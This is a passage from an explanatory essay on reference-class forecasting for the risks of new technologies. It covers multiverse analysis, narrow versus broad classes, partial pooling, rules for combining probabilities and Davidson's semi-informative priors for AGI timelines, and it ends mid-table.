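Here kappa is (0.90 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or 0.44, on a scale where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. This is a sign that the definition of a warning needs work. Even a high kappa would not rule out bias, because two people with the same opinion can make the same mistakes.

Opponents can help by nominating cases. In an early test of structured analogies, Green and Armstrong (2004) had an administrator derive the forecasts, rather than the experts who nominated the cases. Across eight conflicts, 46% of these forecasts were right, compared with 32% of forecasts by experts who didn't use the method. Green's study of alarms was done without this separation, because the two researchers screened and coded the nominated cases themselves.

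Even balanced nominations can distort a rate. Suppose a complete list contains 40 technologies, of which two (5%) had an accident. One side adds ten disasters and the other adds ten harmless technologies. The rate is now 12 in 60, or 20%, because adding equal numbers from each side pulls any rate toward 50%. Using the nominations to test the sampling frame is safer. If the encyclopedia lacks most of the cases that one side considers important, the forecaster should find a better list and count everything on it. Opponents can also object to the definitions before anyone applies them.

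A random holdout tests the rules on cases that did not help to shape them. The forecaster uses a random quarter of the list to find ambiguities, fixes the rules and then codes the rest. If the two parts give very different rates, the forecaster may have fitted the rules to the first part. The test works poorly for rare events. With four accidents among 200 technologies, there is a 31% chance that a random quarter contains none. The forecaster's existing knowledge of accidents such as Chernobyl can also shape the rules, even if those cases are held out.

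The author could instead write the rules for one technology and apply them to another, for example by setting an accident definition for chemical plants and using it for aircraft. *Meta-analyzing the multiverse* (Olsson-Collentine, van Aert and colleagues, 2023) offers some support. It used data from large psychology projects with 211 samples and found that the same analytic choice had inconsistent effects across samples, even when the studies followed the same protocol. If accident data behave similarly, an author who picks a definition to raise the rate for chemical plants can't count on it to raise the rate for aircraft. Borrowed rules may fit badly, though. A threshold of 100 deaths in a single event works for aircraft but would miss a drug that killed thousands of patients one at a time.

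### Running every defensible rule

Sometimes several rules remain reasonable after all these precautions. A multiverse analysis applies every defensible combination of them and reports all the results.

*Increasing Transparency Through a Multiverse Analysis* (Steegen, Tuerlinckx and colleagues, 2016) introduced the method using an earlier finding about fertility and religion. The original researchers had reported that single women were less religious on fertile days, while women in relationships were more religious. Steegen and colleagues listed five choices behind this result, such as which days count as fertile and whether a woman who is dating counts as single. In the first of two samples, the choices gave 120 consistent combinations. Only seven of them (6%) produced a significant result, about as many as chance alone would produce.

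Voracek and colleagues (2019), in *Which Data to Meta-Analyze, and How?*, extended the method to the choice of which studies a review should include, which closely resembles the choice of cases for a reference class. For the sample question, a forecaster might be unsure about three inclusion rules with two options each:

- **Developer:** only people who built the technology, or also their colleagues in the same field.
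- **Warning:** only public warnings, or also private memos.
- **Period:** technologies first used since 1945, or since 1900.

This gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 rates. With invented data, they might be:

| Developer | Warning | Period | Technologies | With an accident | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Builders | Public | Since 1945 | 12 | 3 | 25% |
| Builders | Public | Since 1900 | 20 | 4 | 20% |
| Builders | Public or private | Since 1945 | 20 | 6 | 30% |
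| Builders | Public or private | Since 1900 | 32 | 9 | 28% |
| Builders or colleagues | Public | Since 1945 | 40 | 4 | 10% |
| Builders or colleagues | Public | Since 1900 | 60 | 5 | 8% |
| Builders or colleagues | Public or private | Since 1945 | 60 | 9 | 15% |
| Builders or colleagues | Public or private | Since 1900 | 90 | 13 | 14% |

The rates run from 8% to 30%. The definition of a developer matters most, because including colleagues cuts the rate by roughly half or more, whatever the other choices. The starting year makes little difference.

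The eight rates are not independent evidence, because the same three accidents appear in every row and the whole table describes only 90 technologies. Hoogeveen and Pawel (2025), in *Single-Dataset Meta-Analysis For Many-Analysts And Multiverse Studies*, warn that standard methods for combining studies give overconfident results when all the analyses use one dataset. Adding up the rows would give 53 accidents in 334 cases, with a 95% interval of 12% to 20%. The real total is 13 in 90, with an interval of about 9% to 23%. The first row alone has 3 in 12, with an interval of about 9% to 53%.

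The share of rows is also not a probability. Five of the eight rates are 20% or lower, but this does not mean there is a five in eight chance that the true rate is 20% or lower. Rohrer, Hullman and Gelman discuss this "illusion of probability" in *What's a multiverse good for anyway?* and point out that some combinations may be more likely to be correct than others. A forecaster could add rows at the low end just by finding another way to define a colleague.

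In *Multicurious*, Short, Breznau and colleagues (2026) advise researchers to ask separately whether they could defend each combination on its own and whether it is interchangeable with the others. Someone forecasting a technology whose own builders have warned of disaster could drop the four rows that include colleagues, because those rows answer a different question. The range would then narrow to between 20% and 30%. The forecaster might also reject private memos, because investigators often search a company's files only after an accident, which would leave 20% and 25%. Short and colleagues recommend registering these decisions too, since a forecaster who drops rows after seeing the rates can again choose the answer.

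The number of combinations grows quickly. Ten choices with two options each give 1,024 rates, and Rohrer and colleagues note that some published analyses contain billions. Testing many combinations does not settle a dispute if the two sides disagree about which ones to include. Rohrer and colleagues describe a team whose multiverse analysis of teenagers' use of digital technology found only a small association with well-being. Critics ran another multiverse analysis on the same data, focusing on girls and social media, and found a substantial association.

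Olsson-Collentine and colleagues recommend registering one preferred analysis and publishing the multiverse analysis beside it. For the sample question, a forecaster could register the builders' public warnings since 1900 as the main class and report its figure of 20% together with the range of 8% to 30%.

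## Deciding which cases are similar enough

Whoever writes the inclusion rules has to decide how closely a past case must resemble the new one. A narrow class resembles the target well but usually holds few cases. A broad class holds many cases, some of which may have little bearing on the target. The invented rocket launches from earlier show both problems:

| Class | Launches | Failures | Rate | 95% interval |
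|---|---|---|---|---|
| All launches | 1,000 | 60 | 6% | 5% to 8% |
| First flights of a new model | 100 | 40 | 40% | 31% to 50% |
| First flights by experienced companies | 20 | 4 | 20% | 8% to 42% |

Let *p* be the target's true chance of failure and *q* the true rate in a class of *n* cases. A forecaster who uses the observed rate of that class can expect a squared error of

(*q* − *p*)² + *q*(1 − *q*)/*n*

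The first term is the error from using dissimilar cases, and the second is the error from having too few. Suppose *p* is 20% and the experienced companies also have a true rate of 20%. With only 20 launches, their observed rate will typically be off by about 9 percentage points. If first flights in general have a true rate of 40%, using all 100 launches will typically give an error of about 21 points. But if that rate were 25%, the error would be under 7 points, and the broad class would be better even though its launches are less similar. The forecaster can't use the formula to choose between the classes because it requires *p*, the number they are trying to estimate.

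### Rules for choosing one class

Reichenbach's rule is to use the narrowest class with reliable statistics. For the coming launch, it gives 20% if 20 launches are enough to be reliable and 40% if they are not. The mathematician James Franklin (2010), in *Feature Selection Methods for Solving the Reference Class Problem*, adds that nobody should narrow a class by an irrelevant trait. For example, keeping only Tuesday launches would discard most of the cases without making the rest more similar to the coming launch.

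The rule also fails when two classes overlap and neither contains the other. Franklin quotes an old puzzle about Jones, who is both a Texan and a philosopher. If 99% of Texans and 1% of philosophers are millionaires, is Jones a millionaire? Reichenbach advised collecting data on the overlap, here Texan philosophers. For a new technology, the overlap may be nearly empty. A pilotless air taxi is both a drone and a passenger aircraft. Those two classes have very different safety records, and few pilotless air taxis have ever flown. Franklin calls the problem of combining such conflicting rates unsolved.

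The philosopher Wesley Salmon preferred the broadest homogeneous class. In *Objectively Homogeneous Reference Classes*, he calls a class homogeneous for an outcome if no property divides it into groups with different chances of that outcome. The statistician Cosma Shalizi explains in a book review that such a class is broadest when it contains every case whose traits give the outcome the same probability. This rule would keep Tuesday and Friday launches together but separate first flights from later ones.

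Salmon insisted that a class is not homogeneous just because nobody knows how to divide it. As *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* points out, this makes homogeneity impossible to verify with finite data, because the condition covers every possible division. Rare outcomes make even a rough check difficult. Suppose 2 of 40 technologies had a serious accident. A random split into two groups of 20 has a 49% chance of putting both in the same group, which gives accident rates of 10% and 0%. Among ten random splits, at least one is almost certain to show this pattern, which a trait that affects risk could also produce.

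The philosopher Henry Kyburg wrote rules for cases where the data give only a range for each class. *A Bayesian Solution to the Conflict of Narrowness and Precision* (Wallmann, 2017) describes the version Kyburg published with Choh Man Teng in 2001. In that version, two ranges conflict if neither lies inside the other.

| Situation | Example | Range to use |
|---|---|---|
| One class contains the other, and the ranges conflict | Broad class 40–60%, narrow class 50–80% | The narrow class's, 50–80% |
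| One class contains the other, and one range lies inside the other | Broad class 30–50%, narrow class 25–70% | The tighter one, 30–50% |
| Neither class contains the other | 30–50% and 40–70% | The full span, 30–70% |

For the rocket launch, the experienced companies' range of 8% to 42% conflicts with both broader ranges, so the forecaster uses it. If five of the 20 launches had failed instead of four, the range would be 11% to 47%, and the forecaster would still use it. If six had failed, the range would be 15% to 52%, which contains the 31% to 50% range for all first flights, so the forecaster would have to switch to that class. The sixth failure would therefore raise the bottom of the forecaster's range from 11% to 31%.

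Wallmann objects to this kind of instability and to the way the rules treat every value in a range alike. He illustrates the second objection with an example from an earlier critic. A company orders 51% red balls for its urns, and the share of red balls ordered by its Taiwan division is between 1% and 52%. For a ball from a Taiwanese urn, the rules give 51% and so favor betting on red, although nearly the whole range for Taiwan is below 50%. Kyburg himself conceded in *The Reference Class* (1983) that under his earlier system it was hard to be sure when one had found the right class.

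With a new technology, the narrow class has so few cases that its range is very wide. After three safe flights and no failures, the 95% interval for the failure rate runs from 0% to 56%. The ranges for most broad classes lie inside that interval, so under the rules the forecaster would use a broad class even if it had little in common with the target. For the air taxi, neither the drone class nor the passenger aircraft class contains the other, and the rules would give a range from the passenger aircraft rate to the drone rate.

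The law professor Edward Cheng (2009), in *Law, Statistics, and the Reference Class Problem*, proposed treating the choice as statistical model selection. A class that is too narrow resembles a curve that bends to meet every data point. It fits the chance variation in the old data and predicts new cases badly. A class that is too broad resembles a straight line drawn through curved data. Statisticians have criteria for balancing these errors, and Cheng recommends using one such as the Akaike information criterion:

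AIC = 2*k* − 2 ln *L*

Here *k* is the number of separate rates to estimate, *L* is the probability of the observed data under the best-fitting rates, and a lower score is better. A single rate for all 100 first flights scores 136.6. Separate rates for the experienced companies (4 failures in 20 flights) and the others (36 in 80) lower the score to 134.1, so the narrower class is worth using. If the experienced companies had failed six times and the others 34, separate rates would raise the score to 137.5, and the forecaster should keep all the first flights together.

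Cheng argues that a court needs only to decide which of the two sides' proposed classes is better. He does not claim to find the best possible class, because nobody knows how to find the single best model. Franklin finds this workable but prefers the simpler approach of identifying the traits that correlate with the outcome and using the cases that share all of them. Both discuss problems like that of Charles Shonubi, a heroin smuggler whose sentence depended on how much he had carried on seven earlier trips. The court based its estimate on other Nigerian smugglers caught at the same airport. Shonubi also worked as a toll collector, but it was clear without statistics that other toll collectors were the wrong class.

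For a new technology, neither data nor common sense may be enough. Model selection can show that a company's experience mattered for past rockets, but not whether a rocket with a new kind of engine belongs in the same reference class. It also can't show whether air taxis should be grouped with drones or airliners, because it compares ways of describing the same data, and those data include almost no air taxis.

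### Partial pooling

A forecaster doesn't have to choose between a small class and the broader class that contains it. In partial pooling, the forecaster pulls the small class's rate toward the broader one, and pulls harder when the small class has fewer cases. If *s* of the *n* cases in the small class had the outcome and the broad class has a rate of *q*, the estimate is

(*s* + *mq*)/(*n* + *m*)

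This treats the broad class as if it added *m* cases at its average rate. Laplace's rule of succession has the same form, with *m* = 2 and *q* = 50%.

The right *m* depends on how much the groups within the broad class really differ. If their true rates have a standard deviation of *d* around *q*, a common choice is *m* = *q*(1 − *q*)/*d*² − 1. For the experienced companies, with 4 failures in 20 and a broad rate of 40%, this gives:

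| Standard deviation of true rates | *m* | Estimated failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 95 | 37% |
| 10 points | 23 | 31% |
| 20 points | 5 | 24% |

With a standard deviation of 10 points, a group with no launches gets the broad rate of 40%, and one with 40 failures in 200 launches gets 22%. The estimate also changes gradually, without the jump that Kyburg's rules produce. A sixth failure among the 20 launches would raise it from 33% to 35%. Strictly, the 20 launches should not also count toward the broad rate. Pulling their rate toward the 45% rate of the other 80 first flights would give 33% instead of 31%.

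To estimate *d*, the forecaster can compare many groups, such as first flights by country or by type of fuel, and subtract the variation expected from chance. Wallmann criticizes a shortcut by the philosopher Paul Thorn, who treats the narrow class as a random subset of the broad one. In Wallmann's example, 27.3% of Austrian men smoke, compared with 35.7% of those aged 32. Nearly all large random groups of Austrian men would have smoking rates close to 27.3%, but men of the same age are not a random group. Treating them as one would move the estimate much too close to the national rate.

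A new technology may have only two or three comparable groups, which makes *d* little better than a guess. If the technology differs from all of them in a way that matters, their average is a poor starting estimate. Partial pooling also requires one class to contain the other, so it can't merge the rates for drones and airliners.

### Scoring each case for similarity

The rules so far either include a past case or leave it out, but cases can also be rated for similarity. In structured analogies, the method behind the list of 26 alarms, experts propose past cases, rate how similar each one is to the target, and match its outcome to one of the target's possible outcomes. An administrator then derives the forecast.

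The administrator's rule for turning similarity ratings into a forecast can matter as much as the ratings. Suppose an expert is forecasting a labor dispute and lists three earlier ones. The one rated 8 out of 10 for similarity ended in a settlement, while those rated 6 and 5 ended in strikes. An administrator who follows the most similar case will forecast a settlement, but one who adds up the ratings for each outcome will forecast a strike, by 11 to 8. The administrator should fix the rule before seeing the analogies.

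In the test on eight conflicts described earlier, accuracy was 46% with the method and 32% without it, which was little better than chance. *Structured analogies for forecasting* (Green and Armstrong, 2007) reports that accuracy with the method reached 60% among experts who thought of at least two analogies and had direct experience of the closest one. Letting experts work together did not help.

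The 60% is weaker evidence for the method than it looks. Experts with direct experience of a similar conflict may also know more about the target, and might have done better than 32% without any procedure. The forecasts also covered only eight conflicts, and those about the same conflict could all be right or wrong for the same reason. Few experts will have direct experience of anything similar to a new technology.

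Ratings can also serve as weights for numerical forecasts. If past case *i* had outcome *y*ᵢ and similarity *w*ᵢ, the forecast is

Σ*w*ᵢ*y*ᵢ / Σ*w*ᵢ

Suppose three earlier films made $40 million, $60 million and $200 million, and their similarities to a new film are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1. Their plain average is $100 million, but the average weighted by similarity is $57.5 million. Weighting still involves a trade-off between how similar the cases are and how many of them effectively count. A standard measure of the effective number of cases is (Σ*w*ᵢ)²/Σ*w*ᵢ², which here is 2.2 instead of 3. Giving more weight to the closest film would reduce this number further.

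*Robust analogizing and the outside view* (Lovallo, Clarke and Camerer, 2012) tested methods based on similar cases in two studies. In the first, on private-equity investment decisions, forming a reference class worked better than relying on a few analogies familiar to the decision maker. The second, on film revenues, tested "similarity-based forecasting", which combines a reference class with judgments about individual cases. This method produced better forecasts than regression models, which predict revenue from a film's measured traits.

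These tests are easier to run than a test on technological disasters would be, because film revenues and investment returns come in large numbers and in the same unit. Theising, Wied and Ziggel (2022), in *Reference Class Selection in Similarity-Based Forecasting of Corporate Sales Growth*, object that both Green and Armstrong's method and Lovallo and colleagues' rely on people's judgment to choose similar cases, so memorable cases can still dominate.

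### Choosing a class by its track record

Theising and colleagues chose which kind of similarity to use based on past results. They forecast US companies' sales growth over the next one to ten years, using 303,628 yearly records for 21,808 companies from 1950 to 2019. For each company and year, they looked back over a fixed window and selected the 1% to 5% of records closest on a single measure, such as the change in operating margin (operating profit as a share of sales). They used the later growth of those companies as the forecast distribution.

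The researchers backtested their forecasts, making each one using only earlier data and then comparing it with what happened. If the forecasts are right, 5% of companies should land in the lowest 5% of their forecast distributions, half should land below the median, and so on. The team measured the gap between the expected and actual shares at nine such points. Theising (2024) extended the test to classes based on several measures at once in *Distributional Reference Class Forecasting of Corporate Sales Growth With Multiple Reference Variables*.

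| Reference class | Average gap, one-year forecasts | Average gap, five-year forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Companies similar on several measures | 0.05 points | 0.20 points |
| Companies with a similar change in operating margin | 0.17 points | 0.35 points |
| All companies | 0.50 points | 1.59 points |
| Companies with similar sales | 0.57 points | 1.78 points |
| Same broad industry | 0.73 points | 2.37 points |
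| Same narrow industry | 1.04 points | 2.42 points |

Analysts commonly compare a company with others in its industry. In this test, industry classes produced worse forecasts than the class of all companies over one, three and five years, and narrow industries did worse than broad ones. The broad industry class beat the class of all companies only over ten years. Theising also found that the best classes contained companies similar to the target in at least one respect rather than all.

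These results are less damaging to industry classes than they appear, because the test measures only calibration. Like the forecaster who gave every rocket launch a 6% chance of failure, someone could score well by using the same distribution for every company, start-up or giant. Theising would have needed a different score to reward more informative forecasts, but too many companies had missing data for a fair comparison.

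The best figures are probably also too optimistic. Theising tried 67,420 combinations of measures and methods for each forecast length and reported the best ones. Each forecast used only earlier data, but he chose the best combinations after seeing how all of them had performed. He says he has not tested whether the differences between methods are statistically significant.

Two methods that do very well in backtests can still give very different probabilities for a single company. Each paper used its best one-year method to forecast Amazon's growth from 2018. The class chosen on operating margin gave a 3.5% chance that sales would grow by more than 45%, and the class chosen on several measures gave 12.5%. Yet in backtests across all companies, the two methods had average gaps of only 0.17 and 0.05 points. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* explains how this can happen. With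 about 34,000 data points, its procedure can typically make two fairly accurate models agree to within 5 percentage points on 95% of cases, but the models can still disagree widely about any one company.

The Amazon forecasts also show that a reference class can leave out a company's own record. Professional analysts expected growth of 14% to 23%, which fell between the 73rd and 80th percentiles of Theising's class. After three years of far faster growth in the 1990s, Amazon had come in near the 75th percentile of its classes in most years. Analysts who knew that record had a reason to forecast above the median.

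### Why technology risks rarely allow a backtest

A backtest needs many past cases with known outcomes, and records of their traits from before those outcomes. The best classes based on one measure of company performance required 36 to 40 years of data. The traits must also have kept roughly the same relationship to the outcome over that time. Survivorship is a problem even with good records, because a company's growth counted only if the company remained in the data. Only 48% of the records could be followed for ten years.

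There may be enough rocket launches and construction projects to test whether a trait affects the outcome, but there are too few severe accidents with new technologies. Suppose a forecaster wants to know whether technologies with some trait have a 2% chance of disaster rather than the 1% chance the rest have. An 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level requires about 2,300 technologies with the trait and 2,300 without it. No list of past technologies with good data on both traits and outcomes comes close to that size. To count accidents over a 30-year window, the forecaster would also have to use technologies at least 30 years old.

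Forecasters who have too few disasters to backtest on can use minor accidents instead, but they then have to assume that the same traits predict both. Nuclear power gives reason to doubt this assumption, because the costs of its typical accidents and its largest ones moved in opposite directions after Three Mile Island.

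## Combining several reference classes into one forecast

A forecaster who cannot tell which reference class is best can use several and combine their rates. Muehlhauser (2013), in *Model Combination and Adjustment*, proposed this to resolve reference class tennis. He compares it to choosing a restaurant in an unfamiliar city. Online reviews, a friend's opinion and the diner's usual liking for Asian food each suggest how good a meal will be, and the diner gives the most weight to whichever tends to predict best. Muehlhauser also advises people to say "an outside view" because "the outside view" favors a single class and tends to end the discussion.

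Finally, the forecaster adjusts the combined figure using specific knowledge of the case. In Muehlhauser's example, a diner tastes a fruit that makes sour food seem sweet for about an hour, and sensibly stops relying on the earlier prediction. The Edinburgh planners also thought they had specific knowledge when they cut their allowance from 44% to 24%, so a forecaster should report the figure before and after any adjustment.

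Unlike a diner, who can learn from past meals which sources to trust, someone forecasting the risks of a new technology has no such record. In *Multitudinous outside views*, David Manheim also favors using several outside views, but he warns that the choice among them is subjective. The choice of how to weight them is subjective too.

### Two ways to average

Pooling means combining several probabilities into one by a stated rule. Suppose three reference classes put the chance that a new technology will cause a serious accident in a given year at 1%, 5% and 20%. The forecaster gives them weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The simplest rule is a weighted average:

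0.5 × 1% + 0.3 × 5% + 0.2 × 20% = 6.0%

The main alternative is to average the log-odds. The odds of an event with probability *p* are *p*/(1 − *p*), so a 1% chance has odds of 1 to 99. The forecaster takes the logarithm of each class's odds and averages the results:

0.5 × ln(1/99) + 0.3 × ln(1/19) + 0.2 × ln(1/4) = −3.46

Converting back gives odds of about 1 to 32, or a probability of 3.1%. The choice of rule therefore changes the forecast by a factor of two. Changing the weights can matter just as much:

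| Weights on the 1%, 5% and 20% classes | Weighted average | Averaged log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 6.0% | 3.1% |
| Equal | 8.7% | 4.9% |
| 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 | 11.7% | 7.6% |

The weighted average is right when exactly one class applies and each class's weight is the probability that it is the one that applies. Suppose an insurer covers 100 technologies, of which 50 have a yearly risk of 1%, 30 a risk of 5% and 20 a risk of 20%, but cannot tell which are which. It should expect 0.5 + 1.5 + 4 = 6 accidents a year. If it averaged the log-odds instead, it would expect about three and charge about half of what it needs.

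Averaging log-odds makes more sense when every class gives a rough estimate of the same risk and is as likely to be ten times too high as ten times too low. If the true odds are 1 to 100, one class might give 1 to 1,000 and another 1 to 10. Averaging the log-odds then gives exactly the true odds, while averaging the two probabilities gives 4.6%, more than four times the true probability of about 1%.

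The weighted average is the better default because people who disagree about a new technology usually disagree about what kind of thing it is. But the average can depend heavily on a class the forecaster considers unlikely to apply. In the example, the 20% class has the smallest weight but contributes four of the six percentage points.

Averaging log-odds has the opposite weakness, because a single very low rate can sharply lower the result. If the first class gave 0.01% instead of 1%, the weighted average would fall only from 6.0% to 5.5%, but the log-odds result would fall from 3.1% to 0.3%. A class with a rate of zero would make the result zero regardless of the other classes' rates. A forecaster should therefore apply something like the Jeffreys version of Laplace's rule to each class before averaging log-odds.

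Someone who wants an alarming forecast could add a high-rate class and use the weighted average, while someone who wants a reassuring one could add a near-zero class and average the log-odds. The forecaster should therefore choose the rule and weights before looking up the rates.

### Classes that share cases

Agreement between reference classes can look like independent confirmation even when the classes share many cases. Suppose a forecaster uses two classes of 20 technologies, each with two disasters, so both rates are 10%. The classes share both disasters and eight harmless technologies. Together they contain 30 different technologies, so the combined disaster rate is 2 in 30, or 6.7%. The average of the two rates is higher, at 10%, because it counts both disasters twice but most of the harmless technologies only once.

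Counting a case twice can be reasonable, because a past technology that resembles the new one in two ways may deserve more weight than a technology that resembles it in only one way. But the forecaster should decide this deliberately, rather than count a case twice just because two reference classes overlap.

Double counting also makes the forecast look more certain than it is. If *k* equally reliable classes have errors with a correlation of ρ, their average is only as precise as the average of

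*k*/(1 + (*k* − 1)ρ)

independent classes. With a correlation of 0.5, four classes are worth 1.6 independent ones and ten are worth 1.8. No number of them is worth more than two.

Forecasts from different reference classes can have correlated errors even when the classes share no cases. A list of successful inventions and a list of famous mathematical problems may both leave out efforts that people abandoned and forgot. Averaging the forecasts from the two lists would not remove that bias.

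A forecaster can find the overlap by making a table with a row for each case and a column for each class, then removing one case at a time. In the example, removing one shared disaster would lower both rates from 10% to 5.3%, which shows how much the two classes depend on the same event.

### Weights that change with the evidence

New evidence about the technology should change the weights as well as the forecast. By Bayes' theorem, each class's new weight is proportional to its old weight multiplied by the probability of that evidence based on that class.

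Suppose the technology runs for ten years without a serious accident. The chance of this is 90% if the yearly risk is 1%, 60% if it is 5% and 11% if it is 20%.

| Class | Old weight | Chance of ten safe years | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% a year | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.69 |
| 5% a year | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.27 |
| 20% a year | 0.20 | 0.11 | 0.03 |

The weighted average for the next year falls from 6.0% to 2.7%, although the rate in each class is unchanged. An accident in the technology's first year would instead have raised the weight on the 20% class to 0.67 and the forecast to 14.7%.

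Refusing to update the weights leads to contradictions, as Davidson shows in *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* (2021). In his example, Alex gives 50% weight to the theory that each press of a button has a 50% chance of making a sound, and 50% to the theory that the button never makes one. He never changes these weights. The second theory's weight implies at least a 50% chance that the first three presses will all be silent, since they will be if the button never makes a sound. But Alex also gives every press a 25% chance of making a sound, which implies only a 42% chance (0.75³) of three silent presses.

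Bayesian updating has its own problem when none of the classes is right. If the true risk were 3% a year, enough data would move almost all the weight to the 5% class, because it fits better than the other two. A commenter on Muehlhauser's post describes a 2011 paper by Monteith and colleagues that found a similar problem in machine learning. Standard Bayesian averaging did worse than simpler methods of combining models because it assumed that exactly one model was correct. When the researchers gave weights to mixtures of models instead of single models, the Bayesian method did better than the simpler ones.

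### Davidson's four classes for AGI

Tom Davidson's report for Open Philanthropy, a foundation now called Coefficient Giving, remains the fullest example of combining reference classes for a new technology. Davidson set out to estimate the probability that someone would build AGI by the end of 2036. He counts a system as AGI only if it costs no more than a human doing the same work.

Davidson deliberately ignored how AI works and how good it had become. He imagined a person who went into isolation in 1956, when a conference at Dartmouth College launched the field. This person learned only how much effort went into AI each year and that nobody had built AGI by the end of 2020.

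The obvious starting point is Laplace's rule, with each year as a trial. After 64 years without AGI, it gives a 1/66 chance of AGI in the next year and a 20% chance within 16 years. But it also implies that the researchers at Dartmouth had a 50% chance of building AGI in their first year and a 91% chance within ten years. If each trial is a month instead of a year, the chance within ten years rises to 99%.

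Davidson kept the structure of the rule and replaced the 50% with a much lower starting chance, 1/*N*. His version adds *N* − 1 imaginary failures to the record instead of one, and still adds one imaginary success. After *n* real failures, the chance of success in the next year is

1/(*N* + *n*)

and the chance of another failure is (*N* + *n* − 1)/(*N* + *n*). To get the chance of 16 more failures after the first 64, one multiplies 16 of these fractions:

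(*N* + 63)/(*N* + 64) × (*N* + 64)/(*N* + 65) × … × (*N* + 78)/(*N* + 79)

Each denominator cancels the next numerator, which leaves

(*N* − 1 + 64)/(*N* − 1 + 80)

With *N* = 300, this is 363/379, or 95.8%. The chance of AGI by 2036 is the remaining 4.2%.

Davidson used four reference classes to choose the starting chance. The table applies the formula to each of his figures.

| Reference class | Starting chance per year | AGI by 2036 | Davidson's rating |
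|---|---|---|---|
| Ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build | Above 1/3,000; cautious estimate 1/300, optimistic 1/50 | Above 0.5%; 4.2%, 12% | Most informative |
| Technologies that transformed work and society | Below 1/130 | Below 7.7% | Somewhat informative |
| High-impact technologies that scientists were trying to build in 2020 | Below 1/100, or possibly 1/300 | Below 8.9%, or possibly 4.2% | Weakly informative |
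| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 | 6.4% | Least informative |

The data for the first class come from his supplement *Don't rule out AGI in the first 100 years of trying*, which lists successes such as nuclear power, antibiotics and solar panels. These took 78 years on average, which suggested to him a starting chance between 1/100 and 1/50. He acknowledged that he had picked them because they succeeded, so he lowered his cautious estimate by a factor of three.

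Whether a threefold correction is enough depends on how many efforts failed. Eleven successes at 78 years each make 858 years of work. To cut the success rate to a third, failed efforts would have to add another 1,716 years, or about 17 failures lasting a century each. Davidson did not count the failures, so the correction is a guess. The dates are also imprecise. He measured steam power from the first commercial engine in 1712 to 1860, when steam supplied 80% of power in the United States, and an earlier end date would have made progress look faster.

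For the second class, Davidson found only two good candidates, the invention of farming and the Industrial Revolution. Two events in 10,000 years is a rate of 1 in 5,000 per year. He assumed instead that such an event is more likely in years with more technological progress. This choice of exposure raised the limit to 1 in 130, almost forty times the original rate.

The third class is a check on the method. If a serious research effort is a reason to expect AGI, it is also a reason to expect other technologies, so the method should predict a plausible total number of them. Davidson assumed that scientists were working on ten transformative technologies and that fewer than 0.5 would arrive in ten years on average, which gives each a yearly chance below 1/200. A starting chance of 1/100 falls to 1/200 after a century of failures.

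The conjectures, which AI Impacts collected from Wikipedia, have the best data of the four classes. Davidson nevertheless rated them lowest because he doubted that building AGI is much like proving a theorem.

### No formula for the merger

Davidson recommends weighting each class by relevance and then combining them, either with a weighted sum or informally. When he combined his own classes, he "did not find it useful to use a precise formula". He settled on a range of 1/1,000 to 1/100 and, if he had to name one number, "~1/300, perhaps higher".

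Two of the classes gave only upper limits, which a forecaster can't average with estimates. Even so, using a formula to combine the classes might not have changed the forecast much. If a forecaster treats the limits of 1/130 and 1/100 as estimates, uses 1/300 for the first class, and gives the four classes invented weights of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, the weighted average is about 1/160, and averaging the log-odds gives 1/177. The chance of AGI by 2036 would then be between 6% and 7%. Moving from the cautious to the optimistic estimate within the first class makes a larger difference, raising the chance from 4.2% to 12%.

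The classes also overlap. Steam engines are on the list of successful technologies, and the Industrial Revolution is one of the two transformative events.

Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022), a guide to Davidson's model, calls the reference classes and the later adjustments for growing effort the model's most important parts. The guide mistakenly gives Davidson's starting chance as 4%, which is roughly his result for 2036. A starting chance of 4% would have given 15% for 2036.

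Other inputs matter less. One is the number of imaginary successes, which controls how quickly the forecaster loses confidence after failures. Using half a success instead of one lowers the 4.2% to 3.6%. Davidson credits reviewers Alan Hájek and Jeremy Strasser with pointing out how this number relates to reference classes. The forecaster should use a smaller number if the classes disagree or the cases within them vary a lot, because the starting chance is then less certain.

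Reasonable changes to the date when counting begins also have a modest effect. Starting in 2000, when computing power comparable to a human brain first became affordable by Davidson's estimate, raises the 4.2% to 4.8%. Starting in 5000 BC, on the argument that people have wanted to automate their work since then, cuts it to 0.2% if every year counts as a full failure. But a year in the ancient world saw far less technological progress than a modern one, and when Davidson adjusted for this in three ways, he got between 2.7% and 3.1%.

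### Leaving room for impossibility

AGI might also be impossible. Davidson modeled this as a rival theory with a starting weight of 20%, and updated the weight on the 64 years of failure. With a starting chance of 1/100, the chance of 64 straight failures is 99/163, or 61%. If AGI is impossible, the chance is 100%. The weight on impossibility therefore rises to

0.2/(0.2 + 0.8 × 0.61) = 29%

| Starting chance | AGI by 2036 if certainly possible | Weight on "impossible" after 64 failures | AGI by 2036 overall |
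|---|---|---|---|
| 1/1,000 | 1.5% | 21% | 1.2% |
| 1/300 | 4.2% | 23% | 3.2% |
| 1/100 | 8.9% | 29% | 6.3% |
| 1/50 | 12% | 37% | 7.9% |
| 1/20 | 16% | 52% | 7.7% |
| 1/10 | 18% | 67% | 5.9% |

Past a certain point, starting with a higher probability lowers the forecast. Someone who thought AGI had a 1 in 10 chance of arriving in the first year should be very surprised by 64 years of failure and take this as evidence that AGI can't be built.

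### From 4% to 8%

The calculations so far treat every year since 1956 alike, although AI research effort had grown quickly. Davidson therefore tried two other definitions of a trial. In one, each 1% increase in the total years of work by AI researchers counts as a trial. He estimated that the number of AI researchers was growing by 11% a year, compared with 4.3% for American research in general. This growth would produce more trials by 2036, which raised his estimate of the chance of AGI by then to 8%.

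The other version, which treats each 1% increase in the largest amount of computation used to develop an AI system as a trial, gave 15%. The estimate relies partly on comparisons with the computation in a human brain and in the whole of evolution. Davidson admits that these comparisons depart somewhat from the spirit of a forecast that ignores how AI works.

These versions depend on the first because Davidson used the same 1/300 to derive the starting chance for the researcher version and for part of the computation version. If that number is too low, all three results are probably too low.

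He combined them with a weighted average, and updated the weights on the failure to build AGI by 2020. He set the initial weights by intuition:

| | Low | Central | High |
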